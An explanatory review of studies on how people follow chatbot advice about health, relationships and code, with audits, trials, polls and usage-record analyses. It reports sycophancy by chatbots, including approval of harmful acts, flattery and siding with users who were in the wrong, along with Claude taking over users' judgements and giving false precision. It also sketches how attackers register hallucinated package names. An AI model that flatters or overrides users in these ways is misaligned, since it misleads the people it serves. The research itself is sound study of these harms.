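*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 participants who were representative of the UK population. Most of the researchers were at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their subject, and most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A randomly chosen control group talked with it about hobbies and interests instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report on their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

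Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Someone who had only read a recommended book or taken up walking again could truthfully say they had followed the advice. People may also have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The difference of 16 percentage points is better evidence of what personal advice adds than the 75.6% alone.

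Luettgau and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions to see what made people follow its advice. Telling it to give safer or more practical advice made no reliable difference. Giving it personal details, such as the participant's age and answers to earlier questions, raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers point out that a commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have a larger effect, but the trial did not test this. People were also more likely to follow advice when it surprised them or when the chatbot flattered them. These two results are only correlations, and the one about flattery comes from an exploratory analysis.

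People with serious problems followed the advice somewhat less often, but 62% of those with the most severe problems still did. The severity score combined participants' own ratings with a language model's rating of the conversation. A separate score for how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was had no clear relation to whether people followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes.

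That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly beyond the data. A person with a serious problem who is advised to see a doctor should do so. It is sensible to check advice more carefully when the stakes are higher, but these figures don't distinguish people who checked the advice with a friend or a doctor before following it from people who followed it blindly.

### Why following is not the same as over-reliance

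Following advice is over-reliance in the narrow sense only if the advice is wrong, and the researchers had taken steps to keep harmful advice out. They had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of good and harmful advice, and trained a small language model to apply the same standards. During the trial, the small model screened every chatbot message before the participant saw it, and the chatbot rewrote any message the small model flagged. When the researchers later read the flagged messages, they judged that potentially harmful advice made up 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

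Even if all 22 had followed the harmful advice, they would have been fewer than 1% of participants. The 75.6% therefore measures reliance, not over-reliance. The true rate of harmful advice could be somewhat higher, because the researchers reviewed only the messages flagged by the program, which may have missed some. Harmless advice can also be useless or too vague to test. Advice such as "be kinder to yourself" would pass the filter, and a user could claim to have followed it without doing anything in particular.

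The danger depends on how much of the advice is bad and how readily people follow it. In the triage audit by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies too low. If 62% of patients followed such advice, it would mislead about 32% of those with an emergency (0.52 × 0.62). This is not an estimate of what happens in practice, because the two figures come from different systems, questions and people. But it shows that people's willingness to follow advice could do a great deal of harm in one setting even if it did almost none in another.

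### No lasting gain in well-being

The people who received advice did not end up better off than those who talked about hobbies, though they should have if the advice had been very good. Immediately after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because discussing a hobby is more pleasant than discussing a problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and average well-being in both groups was roughly back where it started. In each condition, between 6% and 8% of participants showed a clinically meaningful worsening of depression or anxiety symptoms.

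People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who ignored it. This was equally true of the control group, so advice on personal problems was probably not the cause. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

These results do not show whether a chatbot is better or worse than the advice people would otherwise get, because no group talked to a friend or a counsellor, and none went without a conversation. The participants also had only one conversation, and few were in serious difficulty. Someone with nobody else to talk to might benefit more than they did, or be more easily harmed.

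### How often chatbots take the user's side

Advice can pass a filter for harm and still mislead the user about a conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) audited 11 models to measure how often chatbots take the user's side. The audit used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts (such as lying or forging a signature), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users judge who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

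The Decoder describes one example in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

On requests for personal advice, 39% of the human replies that took a clear position approved of what the person had done or planned. The models' rate was 48% higher on average. The models also sided with 51% of the forum posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. Overall, the paper reports that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That number is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a difference in percentage points. If so, the models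 approved in about 87% of their replies that took a clear position on the personal requests.

The forum result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that the models had to choose one of two verdicts on each post, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. Because every poster was in the wrong, the result does not show whether the models were biased towards users or just bad at judging conflicts. Including posters who were in the right would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

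The 47% approval rate for harmful acts covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. A typical model took an explicit position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it approved of about 10% of all the statements. Approving of a tenth of them would still be a serious fault. The researchers also counted the omitted replies in other ways and report that the models approved more often than humans did.

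The human replies in the audit came from strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists. Strangers have little to lose by telling someone they behaved badly, while a close friend may be quicker to take their side. The audit therefore shows that chatbots agree with users more than strangers and columnists do, but it does not show that they agree more than a close friend would.

### What a flattering answer does to a quarrel

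Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third, participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

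Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received approval and those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
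| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, probably because they knew far more about the conflict than the chatbot did. In the live chat, willingness to repair was about 10% lower after approval than after criticism. This implies averages of roughly 4.4 and 4.9 on the seven-point scale, so most people probably did not go from wanting to apologise to refusing. The messages participants wrote to the other person differed more clearly, though this analysis was exploratory. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval.

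This may be because the approving replies less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view. If the woman describes the quarrel over her mother's house, the AI has only her account of her brother. Asking her how he might tell the story could change her mind without taking his side.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few friends would be that harsh. Approval may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have shamed them into apologising, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

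In the imagined dilemmas, the forum community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence in being right was a move away from the consensus. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that pressed them to apologise would have misled them. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone later apologised.

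The age of the models matters less here than in the medical trial. The audit ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-5 and several older systems. If newer models flatter users less, the audit's percentages are too high for current chatbots. But the experiments tested how people respond to a flattering reply, and there is little reason to think this depends on which model wrote it.

In the second experiment, participants trusted the reply more and thought it better when they believed that a person had written it, but approval changed their view of the conflict by a similar amount in both cases. A friend who always agrees may therefore do as much harm per conversation as a chatbot. But a chatbot is available at any hour, and people may not notice that it is biased in their favour. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", and approval had a stronger effect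 on those who saw the adviser as more objective.

People also preferred the approving replies, rating their quality about 9% to 15% higher than the critical ones. In the live chat, they trusted the approving chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more willing to consult it again about a similar problem. Companies that train models on users' ratings, or judge them by how often people return, therefore have an incentive to keep the flattery. The experiments measured only stated willingness to return, so they cannot show whether people who received approval used the chatbot more.

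## Trials of technical advice

Programmers can test a chatbot's advice by running the code, which should protect them better than people who ask about their health or a quarrel. But a test reveals only the faults it checks for. A login page can accept every correct password and still let an attacker read the whole database. The tester also has to know what to look for, and many people ask a chatbot for code because they couldn't write it themselves. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to judge it.

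### Wrong answers to programming questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer usually reports at once. Logic errors made up 48%, and code that contains them often runs without an error message.

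The researchers then asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question again. All tested at least part of one answer, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers.

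Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. If they had ignored accuracy, about 62.5% would still have been wrong, because five of ChatGPT's eight answers were. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 77% and 62.5% could easily be chance.

Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which left about four minutes per question to judge two answers. Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when checking required running the code in a programming tool or reading long documentation. People may therefore examine an answer that takes half an hour to test no more closely than one that nobody can test.

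### Code that works but is not secure

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had 47 people, most of them university students, write short programs in which security mattered. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant running on OpenAI's Codex model. The other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web.

People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. For encrypting a message, 21% of them produced a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it. The figures were 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to one folder, and 36% and 50% for adding an entry to a database. Results for the fifth task, in the programming language C, were mixed. The control group had only 14 people, so its 21% for signing a message represents three people. The combined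 effect across all tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment in C, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which programmers with an assistant made only about 10% more security errors.

In the trial by Perry and colleagues, the AI assistant gave one participant code for signing messages, but the code failed to run because a line was missing. The participant worked out the problem from the error message, added the line, wrote tests and submitted the program after it passed them. The program signed messages correctly, but the tests had not detected a flaw that an attacker could use.

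On every task, people with the assistant also rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One of the people with the assistant, who was weak in JavaScript, said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their own code, compared with 7% for people with such experience. This suggests that the people least able to judge the code were the most willing to accept it, though the numbers are small.

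These error rates are out of date. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure code suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a programmer who has seen an assistant succeed many times in a row may test its next answer less carefully.

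Some evidence also comes from real work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub at the time of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. After the ban, the code of less experienced users improved, while experienced users became slightly slower at routine tasks. The less experienced users had apparently been accepting code that was worse than what they would have written themselves, at least with the ChatGPT of that time.

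### Learning a new library with and without AI

A programmer who relies on AI-written code may lose the chance to learn how it works, even when the code is correct. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

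The researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. It could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task on request, whereas Codex had often produced JavaScript when people wanted C. Afterwards, without AI, everyone took a quiz on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind Trio.

The group with AI scored about 50%, and the group without it scored 67% according to Anthropic's own summary. The paper also describes the gap as 17%, but it reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill programmers need to check what an assistant writes. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill.

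People with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average and people without it in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. All 26 people with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second. An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), found that programmers with the assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster. Anthropic suggests that AI saves more time on familiar or repetitive work than on work people are still learning.

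The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap would last. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study the code. A junior programmer with a deadline may be in a similar position, unlike someone who has set aside an afternoon to learn the library.

### Which ways of using the assistant preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had access to AI into six groups by how they used it.

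| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
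| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts took no longer than the average AI user. It therefore seems possible to use an assistant without learning less or losing much time.

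But the participants chose these methods themselves. Those who were more curious, or who already understood more, may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Because only access to AI was randomly assigned, the trial shows that access lowered the average score, but not that someone who usually has the AI write everything would score 86% after asking a few follow-up questions.

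In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied the same distinction over a longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checking which of them reached two international contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Programmers who produce the same work with AI may differ greatly in what they can do without it, so an employer or teacher cannot judge their skill from the work alone.

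### Behaviour that goes with over-reliance

Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying to see whether over-reliance shows in how people work. They also counted how many of 11 false details remained in the finished article summary and how many of 20 remained in the finished travel plan.

The third task was to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. Here the researchers measured over-reliance by comparing each person's two scores. This measure is less reliable because if two people copy the same wrong ranking, the one who ranked the items better alone counts as more over-reliant.

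Liu and colleagues identified five patterns of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Travel plan | Copied and pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so 1–3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task | Summary, travel plan | Pattern did not appear | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
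| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern did not appear |

Hesitation is the most surprising sign, because doubt would seem to make a user safer. These users took their doubts back to the chatbot instead of looking for another source, and one reported arguing with it until "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so one that admitted mistakes might have done less harm. Even so, asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for a test. In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, the people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest quiz scores and took the longest.

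The evidence for the five patterns is tentative. A program sorted the recorded actions into 154 clusters, but only 18 both passed the researchers' checks and had clearly high or low over-reliance. The evidence for the hesitation pattern comes from only nine people. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and some may have copied long passages because they were short of time. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour. None of their tasks involved code or machines.

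### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Suppose the technician asks a chatbot for a script that warns her before a certificate expires, and it tells her to install a package whose name it has invented. The answer is specific and wrong, but she can check it in seconds by running the install command, which fails because the registry has no such package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) notes that nothing harmful happens in that case.

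The same check becomes dangerous if somebody registers the name. An attacker can put many programming questions to a chatbot, collect the package names it invents, and upload malicious code under one of them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If the technician then runs the command, it succeeds and installs the attacker's code, and she will probably take the success as proof that the chatbot was right. To protect herself, she would have to check who published the package and what it contains, which takes longer and requires more knowledge than running the command.

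In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the package references from commercial models, and 21.7% of those from open models, were to packages that did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the others. The questions may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make these rates too low. Small models that people run on their own computers can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that about 25% of the Python packages they named did not exist.

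Even errors as definite as these are hard to count. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it, and a simple registry search won't find the second name.

All five models had 104 invented package names in common. A second chatbot may therefore repeat the first one's error if the technician asks it about the package, perhaps because both were trained on the same mistaken tutorials. She should check the registry instead. If an AI agent installs packages for her, she may never see the name, and agents often don't report such problems.

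Attacks through invented package names seem to be possible but uncommon. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so the rest may be harmless. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware. These figures do not measure how many programmers installed anything harmful, but *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the security researcher Lanyado found developers installing packages registered under invented names.

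### A diagnosis that leads in circles

A technician who tries to install an invented package that nobody has registered loses a minute, because the command fails and she can see what was wrong, but a poor diagnosis can waste her afternoon. Kabir and colleagues describe a programmer whose web page did not show the box for uploading a file. ChatGPT misunderstood the problem and suggested several possible causes, such as a wrong file path or a browser rule about sharing data between websites. The solution was to add an identifier to one element of the page.

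The programmer could check each of ChatGPT's suggestions, but the list as a whole was hard to refute. If he spends ten minutes ruling out each of six causes, the chatbot can suggest six more, and after two hours he knows little more than when he started. The answer "Something is out of balance" is worse, because the technician can keep restarting the server and asking again all afternoon without ruling out any cause.

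Specific answers are therefore generally safer when a failed test is obvious and does little harm. The insecure code in the trial by Perry and colleagues was also specific, but it worked, so the participants who wrote it had no reason to ask again.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Programmers can usually run code on a spare machine and delete it if it fails, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice on rewiring a lamp has to test it on the lamp itself. If the switch interrupts the wrong wire, the lamp will still light, but parts of the fitting will stay live when it is off. Switching the lamp on and off won't reveal this danger, just as running the insecure programs didn't reveal their flaws, and the user may discover the fault by touching a live part.

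The trials with programmers do not measure how often people make mistakes in electrical work with a chatbot's help. Anthropic lists AI's effects on tasks beyond coding as a question for future studies. An amateur electrician might be more careful than a programmer because the risk is physical, or might check less because the proper test requires a meter and the knowledge to use it.

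## Surveys and usage records

Trials show how people respond to advice that researchers arranged for them, but not how many people ask for advice in ordinary life. Surveys rely on what people remember doing. AI companies' records show what people typed, but not what they did after the chat.

### How many people ask about health

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of American adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

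Other recent polls of American adults give lower figures, largely because their questions differed. Gallup asked about AI tools in general as well as chatbots (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). The health policy organisation KFF asked about the past year in *Use of AI For Health Information and Advice* (2026), and a few months later asked how often people use AI for health information in *Use of Social Media and AI For Health Information and Advice* (2026). Pew had also included medical advice in a broader survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

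| Pollster and dates | Adults asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October–December 2025 | over 5,500 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 | Ever use chatbots for medical advice | 20% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
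| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

Someone who asked a chatbot about a rash once last autumn would count as a user in KFF's first poll but not in its second. The strictest wording, in another Pew survey from October 2025, produced a far smaller figure. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports that 7% of adults in that survey said they use chatbots for health information often or extremely often, and 59% said they never do.

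Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) shows that the 20% who ask chatbots for medical advice are a share of all adults, not just of those who use chatbots, as ABC News reports. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly 40% of chatbot users ask them for medical advice.

These polls cannot be combined into a trend, but KFF has asked about monthly use more than once, and the share reporting it rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Chatbots are still seldom people's first source of health information, and YouGov found that 8% of Americans turn to AI first. In KFF's first poll, 80% had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine.

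Search engines now also give AI-generated answers, which makes them harder to distinguish from chatbots. In Gallup's survey, 55% of the people who used AI for health had used AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. Others may read the same summaries without thinking of themselves as AI users, and KFF warns that much of the public may be getting AI-generated health information this way.

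### Relationships and technical problems

Pollsters have asked much less about advice on quarrels and broken machines. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support. Among those under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). These figures could miss someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to her brother, since she may not think of this as seeking emotional support. For technical advice, the nearest figure is the 38% of employed adults who use chatbots for tasks at work, and those tasks presumably include writing letters as well as repairing servers.

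For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations in OpenAI's records from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 4.2% were about computer programming.

People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even topics with small shares accounted for many messages. If the shares for the whole period also held in that month, about 50 million messages a day were about relationships and personal reflection, and about 110 million were about programming.

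The 1.9% can be consistent with Pew's finding that 10% of all adults use chatbots for emotional support, because the 1.9% is a share of messages, not people. Those adults are about 20% of chatbot users. If they were as active as other users and devoted a tenth of their messages to personal matters, those messages would make up 2% of the total.

OpenAI's figure is probably too low as a measure of personal advice. The sample excluded deleted conversations, and people may be more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a recipe. Also, if a user asked ChatGPT to draft a message to her brother, the model that sorted conversations by topic may well have classified the request as writing, a category that includes emails and other communications.

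Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by purpose. About 49% were "asking", which they define as seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. Another 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a text or a program, and 11% expressed views or feelings without asking for anything. People therefore use ChatGPT as an adviser at least as much as they use it to do work for them. The "asking" messages grew faster than requests to produce something and received better ratings from users, though a good rating does not mean the advice was right.

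The mix of requests differs from one chatbot to another, so one company's records are a poor guide to what people ask another company's chatbot. In a sample from December 2025, software development made up about 40% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

### What people do with the answer

Few surveys have covered whether people check what a chatbot tells them. *Online Health Information-Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people on the paid survey site Prolific. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 12 had cross-checked it and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

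Yun and Bickmore reasonably interpret the low rate of following advice as caution, but caution does not explain why people also checked less. At least 18 of the 30 people who followed the advice had not cross-checked it, since only 12 people cross-checked at all. The survey included so few chatbot users that the true share who cross-check could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, even if paid survey-takers were typical of the public.

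Larger polls have instead measured whether people follow up with a professional after using AI. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so more than half of the young users did not see a doctor or other provider about it.

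Patients who saw a doctor afterwards did not necessarily check the chatbot's answer, since they may have had an appointment anyway and never mentioned the chatbot. Those who stayed at home were not necessarily making a mistake, because many people who ask about a cold or a diet do not need a doctor. KFF did not ask what the problem was.

Gallup's question was closer to over-reliance. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said the information had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, but its partner West Health (2026) estimates that 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the percentage is safer to use. Some of the skipped visits would have been unnecessary, but others may have been urgent. In the triage audit by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT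 Health both overestimated and underestimated urgency, and a patient who stays at home cannot easily tell which error it made in his case.

Most people in Gallup's survey used AI alongside a doctor. Among recent users, 59% researched a question before a visit and 56% after one. This may do some good, since 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. But some people also turn to chatbots because of cost or poor access to care. Among adults in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. Advice to check with a doctor does not help people much if they cannot pay for the visit.

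About 11% of the recent users Gallup surveyed said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Because this figure depends on users' own judgement, it leaves out harmful advice they didn't recognise and may include sound advice that seemed alarming.

Some people act on a chatbot's advice without fully trusting it. In Gallup's survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and about a third distrusted it, yet more than three times as many had skipped a visit because of it as strongly trusted it. In KFF's second poll, 69% of monthly users were confident that they could tell true AI health information from false, compared with 51% of people who use AI less often or never. Practice may have improved their judgment, or confident people may use chatbots more. Users' confidence is weak evidence that they would notice a bad answer, because readers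 in the experiments by Shekar and colleagues rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

Most surveys leave out how a person and a chatbot reach a decision together. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

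Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. On moral judgement, for example, a user who occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion would count as mild, and one who trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance as severe.

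The researchers compared these ratings with human ones, and more than 95% came within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would also come within one level of every human rating except "severe". A one-level error can also change a rating from "mild" to "moderate" or the reverse, and several of the study's main results depend on that distinction.

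Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might confirm a delusion or invent information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development.

These rates do not measure how many people came to harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that it is often appropriate for patients to defer to doctors, which gives doctors great influence over them. Someone who asks Claude to decide whether she should leave an abusive partner has handed over a judgement, but the answer may be sound and consistent with her values.

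The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found that users adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are likely underestimates, because people who regret following advice often do not return to say so.

In a typical case of the second kind, a user asked what to write to a partner or relative, and Claude supplied the exact wording, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it. Some users later said the message did not sound like them and they should have trusted their own intuition. The woman could easily have the same experience if she sends a message that reads well but that her brother recognises at once as somebody else's.

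When Claude gave users a distorted picture, it was most often by agreeing with them, and next most often by false precision, meaning a definite answer to something nobody could know. Outright invention was less common. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which is among the hardest things for a user to check.

The users seldom resisted, and in conversations about moral judgement nearly all of them asked for a verdict, such as whether they or their partner had been in the wrong. Conversations that distorted reality tended to escalate as the user built on each confirmation. Those about moral verdicts or actions more often stayed at the same level, with users returning for instructions at each new step.

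### How users rated those conversations

Claude users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted, or made a moral judgement, in a way that conflicted with their own values. Anthropic notes in its post on the study that users tend to like such exchanges in the moment but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. Users who had adopted a false belief, however, still gave better ratings than average, presumably because they did not know that it was false. The low ratings after regretted actions are partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were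 among the signs the classifier looked for.

These ratings support the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people prefer a chatbot that approves of them, and they come from real users instead of participants in an experiment. But the users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained reply to the same question.

A further test suggests that ordinary training does little to correct the problem. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt it into taking over the user's judgement. They then scored the replies with a preference model, which serves as the reward model in RLHF. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share that took over the user's judgement. Training with this preference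 model would therefore probably not have made the problem worse, but it would not have removed it either.

In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to these models alone. Personal conversations may have become a larger share of those rated because models made fewer basic mistakes and fewer people complained about them.

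### Whether heavy use causes distress

Some users appear to depend on Claude for everyday decisions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, including some in which people asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of them, the user had lost or rejected other sources of support. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was in severe distress or crisis, and these conversations had a higher potential for harm.

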